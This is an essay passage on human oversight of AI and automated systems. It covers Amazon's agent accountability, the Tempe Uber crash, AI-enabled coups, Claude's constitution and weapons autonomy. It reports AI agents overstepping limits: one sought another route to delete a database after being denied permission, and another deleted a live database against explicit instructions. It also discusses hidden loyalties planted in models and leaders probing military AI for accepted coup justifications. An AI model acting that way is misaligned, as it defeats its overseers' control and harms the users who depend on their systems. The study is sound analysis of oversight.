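A June 2026 interview with Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, supports both sides. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Brandwine says that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job, then an okay job, and quite soon a poor one. He compares this to a hospital emergency department, where a new nurse jumps at every alarm but stops responding after weeks of false ones, and eventually a patient comes to harm.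 Brandwine calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people skip a step, nothing terrible happens, and skipping it becomes normal. Lyons adds that it also occurs among firefighters and Army pilots, who risk their own lives, so even sharing the danger does not reliably keep people alert.

But Brandwine also said that humans, unlike agents, fear losing a job or going to jail, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. The two observations are compatible, because a penalty affects behaviour when it seems likely, and it seems unlikely to someone who has approved five hundred harmless commands.

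Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". The person who deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, even if she didn't approve each step. This includes an outage caused by a script the agent wrote and ran. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs show that an agent acted on behalf of Eric, not that Eric acted himself. According to The Next Web, the aim is to make people think about how they deploy agents without making them afraid to use agents at all.

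This arrangement attaches consequences to the decision about how much access to give an agent, which comes up only occasionally, so a person can consider it properly. Users of Claude Code already seem to behave this way, since they reject many plans but hardly any prompts. However, the deployer's fear does not affect the agent's own choices. Brandwine described an agent that was asked to upgrade a database and became fixed on deleting and recreating it. When told that it lacked permission, the agent looked for another way to do it. Amazon got far better results by explaining that deletion would disrupt a live service and telling the agent not to disrupt it. So an agent can take consequences into account without fearing them, if someone tells it what they are. Amazon also sets fixed limits on what agents may do, and Brandwine considers none of these measures foolproof.

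End-to-end accountability could also become a way of blaming the person most directly involved. Last Week in AWS, a commentary on Amazon's cloud business, describes an outage of a cost-reporting service in mainland China that the Financial Times had linked to AI. Amazon attributed it to "user error", meaning badly configured access controls. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes another incident, in which the company blamed an engineer for acting on inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Both explanations may be accurate, but they don't establish who let the tool operate with those permissions or who should have kept the wiki up to date. After the wiki incident, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, which puts a person back into the kind of role that Brandwine thinks people perform badly.

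### The responsibility gap

Whether it is fair to hold the deployer responsible depends on how much control she has. Matthias starts from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the device will do, and she accepts responsibility for the result by using it as described. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode.

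Learning machines disrupt this division. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and costing his firm money. Nobody chose to leave him there. The elevator's behaviour depended on what it had learned in the building, which its manufacturer could not predict. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designer cannot treat each one as a defect to remove. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine causes harm but no one had enough control over its action to deserve the blame. He thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

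Matthias argues that putting a human expert in charge does not close the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, which would be unnecessary if a pathologist had to be there to supervise it. In other cases the expert is present but cannot keep up with the machine, a problem Bainbridge had already described. Requiring the expert's signature would then make her responsible for something she cannot control, which is the injustice Matthias wants to avoid.

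Matthias's argument is weaker when applied to the person who decided to use the machine. She may be unable to predict exactly what an agent will do, but if she knew that agents sometimes delete databases and gave one access to a live database anyway, she had control over that risk. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without advertising its dangers. This is a good reason to blame people for reckless deployment, but it does not justify blaming a careful deployer for every bad outcome.

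Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but compensation is an easier problem than blame. The law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless, and insurance can spread the cost. The executive's firm would get its money. That would not satisfy someone who believes victims deserve an answer from a person at fault, and in a genuine accident there is no such person.

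### Moral crumple zones

Institutions and the public often blame someone whether or not she had control. Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator in an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank, and other readings suggested too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made the accident worse. But managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe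 and had told workers to cut corners on valve tests to save money. A presidential commission described systemic problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish does not think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had set off the fault by entering commands quickly, but patients and the press blamed the manufacturer. The machine's display had shown the technicians that no dose was delivered, and months of inquiry had traced the error to software before the public heard of it. An operator is more likely to be blamed when a dramatic accident makes the news within hours and she could apparently have prevented it.

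Elish writes about public perceptions of fault, not legal liability, and her cases do not establish how common the pattern is. They do show that the argument for making decision-makers bear the consequences applies only to people who could have prevented the harm. Punishing someone who could not have prevented it gives that person no useful incentive and lets those who could have prevented it off lightly.

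### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was on the loop as a check, sitting behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

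| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but never identifies her as a pedestrian | Had glanced down at about 6 seconds |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve onto the straight | Still looking down, though Herzberg is in plain view |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, then holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

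The software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime.

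The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She does not fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had some control over the outcome and did not use it.

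Uber had made that failure more likely and more dangerous. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. It also observed that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as the system improves.

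The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to the attorney of another county, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter in March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, gave no reasons, and returned the case for further investigation. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was only a matter of time once the company had put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

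Uber faced some consequences: it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). When it resumed testing elsewhere in December 2018, it had restored the Volvo's emergency braking, changed the software to account for jaywalkers, and begun to remove the braking delay. According to Uber, the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Pressure on the company made the car safer. It is hard to see what Vasquez's sentence could have added, unless it frightened other backup drivers into watching the road.

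There is some evidence on how much such fear achieves, because Uber's operators already faced penalties. Uber's rules made using a phone at the wheel grounds for dismissal, and Arizona law forbade drivers to watch television. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors rarely checked video from the cameras facing the operators, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance reward a few months earlier. The penalty was serious, but nothing in her experience gave her reason to expect it. She was also unhurt in the crash that killed Herzberg.

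### Defensive decisions, cover-ups and catastrophes

Critics of making decision-makers bear the consequences reply that fear can make decisions worse. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare cases. If a social worker overrides the algorithm and a tragedy follows, people blame her for ignoring the data. If she follows it and it discriminates, they blame her for enforcing the bias. She therefore has a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend, which will often be agreeing with the official system. Fear would then strengthen automation bias in the cases where the machine is wrong.

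The remedy is to hold people accountable for how they reached a decision, not only for how it turned out. Htin suggests a sentencing system in which judges must enter their own reasoning before they see the computer's risk score, then reconcile the two if they differ. A judge who has done this has her own reasoning to defend, not just the score. This takes time, so it suits a courtroom much better than a stream of shell commands.

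Fear also gives people a reason to hide mistakes, which prevents others from learning from them. At Three Mile Island, the plant's management and the federal regulator concealed the extent of the damage from the public. After the Tempe crash, Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. As the Tempe case suggests, logs and cameras reduce the need to rely on anyone's word. Another remedy is to separate finding out what happened from punishing people for it. The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. Witnesses therefore risk less by being candid with it, although prosecutors can still build their own case, as they did in Tempe.

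The objection is more serious when the possible harm is enormous. Punishing somebody afterwards repairs nothing, and if the harm is large enough there may be no court left to do it. Defenders reply that the threat does its work beforehand. Htin relies on a rule from American negligence law, the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm:

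B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a firm could spend $1 million to remove a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, so the firm ought to pay. But if the firm is worth only $1 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $100,000. It saves money by running the risk, even if a court would certainly hold it liable.

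Insurance could correct this in advance. Htin notes that a firm will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than the extra premium the firm would otherwise pay. For the firm in the example, that works only if the law requires cover for the full $100 billion and some insurer can provide it. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Htin proposes that companies report near misses to a central database, which should help with failures that give some warning. Others would assign duties to designers according to how much they control, so that responsibility does not depend on finding one culprit.

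Shared fate can deter recklessness even when no court would survive to punish it, which is its main attraction where the harm could be global. An officer who must judge whether a missile warning is real, as Stanislav Petrov did in the Soviet Union in 1983, knows that a mistake could kill him too. But decision-makers who fear for their own lives don't necessarily give proper weight to the lives of others. Someone who would accept a one in 1,000 chance of dying in return for wealth or victory may impose the same risk on billions of people who would get neither.

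## The case that operators check the people who command them

Some of the worst things governments do, such as firing on a crowd or arresting a parliament, are intended, unlike car crashes or wrong diagnoses. A machine that carries out such an order has worked exactly as designed. People who oppose automation on political grounds want a human operator in the loop because she might not carry out the order.

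The argument relies on a second sense of independence, political rather than statistical. An operator is independent of her commander in this sense if his decision is not enough to make her act. She can refuse, take an hour to ask what the order is for, or tell a journalist about it. The commander is the controller, and the operator who is supposed to carry out his decision is also a check on it. He needs her cooperation, and automating her work removes that need even if every machine works exactly as promised.

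### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this argument to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They begin by observing that even dictators need soldiers to use the weapons, civil servants to run the ministries, and other people to keep the economy going. Someone planning a coup must persuade enough of them to help and the rest not to interfere. In mature democracies this rarely works, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

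AI that could replace those people would remove the obstacle, since a developer could build it to obey one person. Davidson and his co-authors don't think this would happen by default, and they expect pressure to make military systems follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to want machines that follow his orders. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which should prevail when they conflict.

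A leader would not need to automate the whole army to stage a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces can win if the rest of the army does not intervene. This history is good evidence that coups depend on what soldiers are willing to do. The claim about machines is more speculative. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and that can control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought described those capabilities as far beyond the systems of 2025.

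Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a plotter. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to pay taxes, work and serve in the army. They suspect that the second reason matters more. Security forces can refuse particular orders, and if a government badly harms the population it recruits them from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Replacing taxpayers, officials and police with AI might improve public services at every step, but the government would need the cooperation of fewer and fewer people, and elections could continue while having less influence over it.

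The evidence for this is historical analogy. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them. But even an oil state needs human police, and we have no example of a state that doesn't depend on people at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If automation stalled after the tax office was automated but before the police were, the police could still refuse orders. This objection is weaker against the argument about coups, because a few obedient units might be enough to carry one out.

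### Seoul, Washington and Gwangju

President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to demand that he lift it. The troops' helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts that Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused clearance three times because the people asking would not say clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, and they reached the Assembly at 11:40. Lawmakers voted to end martial law at 1:02 a.m.

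The delay alone was not enough, since the troops still had 82 minutes before the vote. Yoon had ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Soldiers broke windows and entered the building, but they tried to avoid violence. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that thousands of people outside blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers climb the walls. In the ruling that later removed Yoon from office, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the Constitutional Court found that the prompt vote was "only possible due to public resistance and the passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police. The legal rule alone could not have secured this outcome. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that another president ignored a similar vote in 1952.

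Refusal also kept some troops in their barracks. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, reported that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, though other corps did.

In the second case, in October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, and both left office that evening. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. The refusals drew public attention to the order, though they did not stop it. After a public outcry, Nixon agreed to surrender tapes he had been withholding and accepted a new special prosecutor. He resigned less than ten months later.

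Nixon needed only one willing official, whereas Yoon needed a whole series of people to do their part on time. That difference matters a great deal. Suppose a plan needs all of 20 officers, and each would obey with a probability of 90%. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If a plan needs only one of three officials, and each has a 50% chance of obeying, it succeeds 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88% of the time. People who often refuse can therefore be a weak check on a commander who can replace them, and even people who nearly always obey can be a strong check if the plan needs every one of them.

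However, soldiers don't decide independently. They watch one another, and coup leaders try to make success look inevitable. In May 1980, during General Chun Doo-hwan's military takeover, South Korean paratroopers beat and then shot civilians in Gwangju who were protesting martial law. They killed well over a hundred people by the official count. Enough soldiers obeyed for the army to retake the city, and Chun ruled the country until 1988.

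Amnesty International says the soldiers who resisted in 2024 were acting on the lessons of Gwangju. The Ministry of National Defense later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders. The paratroopers sent to the Assembly had grown up with films and novels about military rule, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. That helps explain why the same army behaved so differently than it had at Gwangju, but it also means this check on commanders depends on what a generation happens to have learned.

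Even in 2024 it was hard to tell obedience from refusal. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent hundreds of officers to keep lawmakers out, and the Constitutional Court removed him for it (Newsday, 2025). Yet he testified that he had decided not to carry out an order to arrest them (Financial News, 2025). Won counts Colonel Cho Sung-hyun among the heroes of the night because he told his troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. One special prosecutor agreed that the colonel's response was passive or amounted to refusal. In August 2026 a second special prosecutor's team indicted him for his part in deploying the troops, a case described in The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Someone who doesn't yet know which side will win has a reason to obey slowly, and this makes genuine refusals hard to count afterwards.

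### How a refusal becomes a defect

Suppose an army compares soldiers with machines by the share of orders they carry out. Out of 10,000 orders, the soldiers fail to carry out 100 and the machines 10, so the machines look ten times more reliable. But if one of the soldiers' 100 failures was a captain refusing to fire on a crowd, the army has counted her refusal the same way as a machine's flat battery. Colonel Kim, who received three requests for clearance in one night and granted none, would also score badly by this measure.

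An operator who refuses an unlawful order has failed if his job is to carry out every order, but not if it is to carry out only lawful ones. Under the second definition, somebody has to decide which orders were lawful before calculating his reliability, and the person who gave the order may well outrank whoever decides. Ordinary trials are also unlikely to include an order to arrest a parliament, so an army could automate its soldiers without ever measuring the check it had lost. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to test military AI on a very wide range of scenarios before anyone deploys it.

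Kulveit and colleagues argue that states will adopt AI partly because systems under firm control, unlike human officials, would not build up power of their own, take bribes or "challenge authority based on personal convictions". Corruption and principled refusal both occur because officials have purposes other than their superiors', so a government that automates to end corruption will also lose principled refusal.

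### Machines that refuse

A developer can respond by training the machine to refuse. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith start from the same history as Davidson and his co-authors. People who grab power illegitimately have needed others to cooperate, and AI could do the work instead. Askell and Carlsmith therefore want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

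Claude's constitution forbids outright any help with the most flagrant attempts to seize power. In less obvious cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. If Claude is persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that it is being manipulated.

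A machine that behaved this way could be a better check than a person, because it would have no pension or family that anyone could threaten. Testers could give it thousands of invented orders before deployment, which would be hard to do with a human officer. It would also refuse to join a mutiny. Human soldiers, like the ten in Ghana, can join one, because coups depend on the same freedom to disobey that helped to save the Assembly in Seoul.

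The constitution is a statement of aims, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. It covers Anthropic's general-access models but doesn't fully fit some specialised ones, so an army might buy a model with different rules. The disobedience it calls for is also limited. Claude should normally raise concerns or decline to continue rather than do anything more drastic, because it often lacks context, cannot always verify what it is told and may be the target of a deception. Richardson's refusal mattered because the public heard about it, whereas a commander whose model quietly declines is free to ask someone else.

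Forethought also wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups, but warns that if developers train military AI to follow the letter of the law, a leader might justify a coup with a legal loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously. With AI advisers and enough computing power, he could search for an argument the AI would accept. If he had a copy of the military AI, he could even test many versions of his request on it in private, which Yoon could not have done with Colonel Kim before sending the helicopters.

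### One developer, every copy

Even a model that no argument can persuade will refuse orders only while its developer wants it to. Someone who wants the support of 20 colonels has to persuade each of them, and any of them may go to the newspapers. A developer can change every copy of a model it runs by retraining that model, which is a separate danger from identical copies making the same mistake. The instruction in Claude's constitution to refuse Anthropic does not solve this problem, because Anthropic can rewrite it. Askell and Carlsmith expect the constitution to change in important ways, and the blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make it hard to amend. Keeping it easy to amend is sensible while it may contain serious mistakes, but this also lets Anthropic loosen a rule that is supposed to bind Anthropic.

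The constitution also gives human oversight priority over Claude's own ethical judgment. Claude may decline to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it. This is reasonable, because a model with bad values that resisted correction would be far more dangerous than one that accepted it. But the rule works as a check on power only if Claude can tell when the people correcting it have no right to do so. A soldier whose general has joined a coup faces much the same problem, except that the people correcting Claude can also retrain it. *Three Ways to Make Claude's Constitution Better* calls the behaviour expected of Claude when those people lack legitimate authority "extremely unclear".

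*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* raises a different doubt, noting that people usually reserve conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. This argument, however, depends less on whether Claude has a conscience than on who can alter its behaviour.

At present, an AI developer's employees are also a check on tampering with its models. Someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals, or make it secretly loyal to him, would need engineers to do the work and colleagues to overlook it. Forethought warns that this protection will disappear if AI systems take over AI research. A chief executive could then tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors. Forethought recommends that outside auditors look for such loyalties, with access to the model's internals and training data, and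 that several people review how staff use AI inside the company.

It also suggests, more tentatively, a rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic uprising to human troops. An army could then automate its defences against foreign attack, but a president who wanted to do what Yoon tried would still need soldiers willing to help him. If software enforced the rule, someone would have to make sure neither the president nor the developer could quietly remove it.

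## The case for moving human judgment to design and deployment

Some writers think people should exercise most of their judgment when they design and deploy a system. These writers accept that people supervise fast machines badly, but they still want people to decide what a system is for, limit what it may do and keep the power to stop it, without having to approve each action. A rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens, for example, would be a human decision about the use of force made long before any particular shot. Brandwine's similar scheme at Amazon makes whoever deploys an agent answer for what it does.

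### The white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, applies this position to weapons in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks a last-moment override in combat is least reliable where errors do the most harm, because an operator who must approve or veto a strike has little time, incomplete information and often no way to undo a mistake. This contradicts the common assumption that a person's approval of each decision matters more as the stakes rise. He accepts that an override can sometimes work in traffic management or routine policing, where people can see errors and revisit decisions.

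In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, with little else to go on. Soldiers or a drone spot a white van that may be harmless or carrying explosives. Operators look at how it moves, the time of day, how close it is to known threats and whether it is behaving unusually for the area. Defenders of human approval say nobody can program that kind of judgment. Santoro replies that if the cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the operator is instead relying on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue, he argues, nobody should trust it with a life-and-death decision. He also rejects the objection that every battle is different, because he sees no reason to expect one person under extreme time pressure to do better in a situation too novel for a model trained on extensive operational data.

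Whoever decides, there are two possible errors: missing a real threat and striking people who pose none. Santoro wants doctrine and rules of engagement to fix the balance between them in advance, because individual operators under pressure would not strike it consistently. Standard decision theory makes the choice explicit. Let p be the probability that the van is a threat, M the harm of missing a real one and W the harm of a wrongful strike. Striking has the lower expected harm when

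p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W ÷ (W + M)

If leaders regard a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed threat, the system should hold fire unless p is above 90%. The ratio is a moral and political judgment that can't be derived from facts about a particular van. An operator under fire also applies an unstated ratio of this kind, and hers may change after she has lost a friend.

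Santoro would keep people in operations but change their job to monitoring the system's overall performance. They would look for anomalous outputs or a drift in the pattern of engagements, and step in if the system seemed to be failing. Responsibility would be graduated, as it is in military law, which distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. A soldier who misreads ambiguous signals faces different consequences from one who acts recklessly. Similarly, an engineer who followed established protocols in good faith would bear less responsibility than one who ignored known failure modes, and a procurement officer who evaluated the system rigorously would bear less than one who did not. This would direct blame towards people who had some control, and away from Elish's moral crumple zones. But dividing responsibility among a dozen people may make it hard to punish any of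 them.

Santoro offers no measurements, and he tends to treat high stakes and short deadlines as the same thing. Planners choosing a building to bomb tomorrow face enormous stakes, but they have hours to check whether it is a school. His argument about the van also overlooks operators who know something the system doesn't. A soldier who has just watched children climb into the van needs a way to stop the strike, not special intuition. Santoro partly allows for this by limiting his claim to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", but commanders can't assume every operator fits that description.

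Watching for drift is also slow. If the share of strikes that are wrongful rises from 2% to 6%, the expected number of wrongful ones in the next 50 rises from one to three. A system still running at 2% would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so the monitor could not be confident that anything had changed, even if she learned immediately which strikes were wrongful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks to prevent future harm. Santoro's monitors would mostly provide systemic oversight, which might save the people in later vans but probably not those in the first few.

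### Ghanem's action envelope

Ghanem reaches a similar position in software security by asking what people would still have to do if independent machines did all the checking they could. One remaining job is setting the specification. A machine can check whether a program meets a stated requirement, but if the requirement permits a harm or omits a case, the program will pass. The people or organisation the system is for must decide what it should do, because they are entitled to make that decision even if they make it badly.

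People must also be accountable for the system, because current governance rules make a named person or organisation responsible for its risks, though Ghanem grants that a country could change those rules. Finally, people need a last-resort power to halt the system from outside, because an attacker who has corrupted a model may have compromised every check that runs on it. A simple, separate watchdog program could trigger the halt, but somebody has to decide whether to trust the watchdog and where to set its thresholds. None of these jobs involves approving individual actions.

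Some security decisions are too urgent to wait for human approval. For these, Ghanem proposes an *action envelope*, a class of actions that an accountable person authorises in advance, within stated bounds. Each action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine takes these actions immediately, and people audit them afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and if they can't wait, the machine must not take them.

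One of Ghanem's examples is blocking a source of suspicious traffic, with the block expiring automatically. Suppose attackers are trying thousands of stolen passwords a minute on an online pharmacy's login page. The head of security has authorised the machine to block any internet address for up to 30 minutes, and up to 500 addresses at once. It detects attacks from 200 addresses and blocks them within seconds. A whole office building shares one of these addresses, so some genuine customers can't log in, but the block ends after half an hour even if nobody notices the mistake. The next day a reviewer examines a sample of the blocks, finds the error and tightens the rule. If the attack spreads to 5,000 addresses, the machine reaches its limit and has to call a person. It can't raise the limit itself, because under Ghanem's scheme only people may change an envelope.

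Ghanem considers reversibility the most important condition because it "converts an error into a cost". In a 2025 incident, an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database although its user had explicitly told it not to make changes. The data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot. The platform's owner then separated test data from live data, improved its ability to undo changes and added a mode that lets the agent plan but not act.

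Ghanem's rules would contradict Santoro if applied to the white van. A strike is irreversible and has severe consequences, and there may be no independent way to confirm what the van contains. For a software action like that, Ghanem would let the machine advise but leave the decision to a person. Ghanem does not extend the framework to physical systems, which often cannot reverse their actions, and thinks they need separate treatment. Still, the comparison shows a serious disagreement among people who want to move judgment to the design stage. They can agree fairly easily about temporary blocks on a login page, but not about irreversible actions, the ones people most want a human to approve.

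Some evidence suggests that machines can do useful security work without supervision. Ghanem cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which the rules prohibited human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. However, Ghanem reports no experiment on envelopes themselves. It is plausible that auditing a sample of bounded actions will catch more errors than approving a large number one by one, but Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis to test.

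### What the rules require

According to Ghanem, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene or halt them. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. In many systems, a capable supervisor with a working stop button could meet that description without approving every output.

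The requirement does not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring.
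- 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. Machinery will be handled separately. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the European Commission can add AI requirements under the existing Machinery Regulation.

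One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Companies therefore have time to prepare, but little official detail on what effective oversight involves, and it may be hard to achieve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require, and that such policies can make a flawed system look legitimate. Legal scholars have since applied the same criticism to Article 14.

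In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, guidance that offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS agrees with Santoro that a human reviewer cannot make up for a defective system, and it wants systems to have safeguards that stop them from operating in conditions they can't handle. But it considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. It also warns that people who review only a sample of past decisions may discover harm too late and miss errors outside the sample.

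EDPS describes a case in which the problem was largely how an organisation treated its reviewers. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, training them on examples of the system's failures and protecting them from reprisals when they disagree with it. These remedies suit an employment office, where decisions can usually wait a day, but they would do little for a soldier with five seconds to decide about a van.

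The AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, including under realistic conditions. Certain weapons need a senior review before development and another before fielding, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. Santoro points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every use of force. He thinks it permits his approach, but that the armed forces have fallen into the habit of relying on last-moment human override.

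In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. The revision was still pending when Tan (2026) discussed it on 24 July in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

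Shorter testing should worry Santoro more than it worries someone who trusts operators to veto bad strikes. If people exercise most of their control before deployment, testing is their best chance to discover that the system confuses delivery vans with car bombs.

### Failures nobody foresaw

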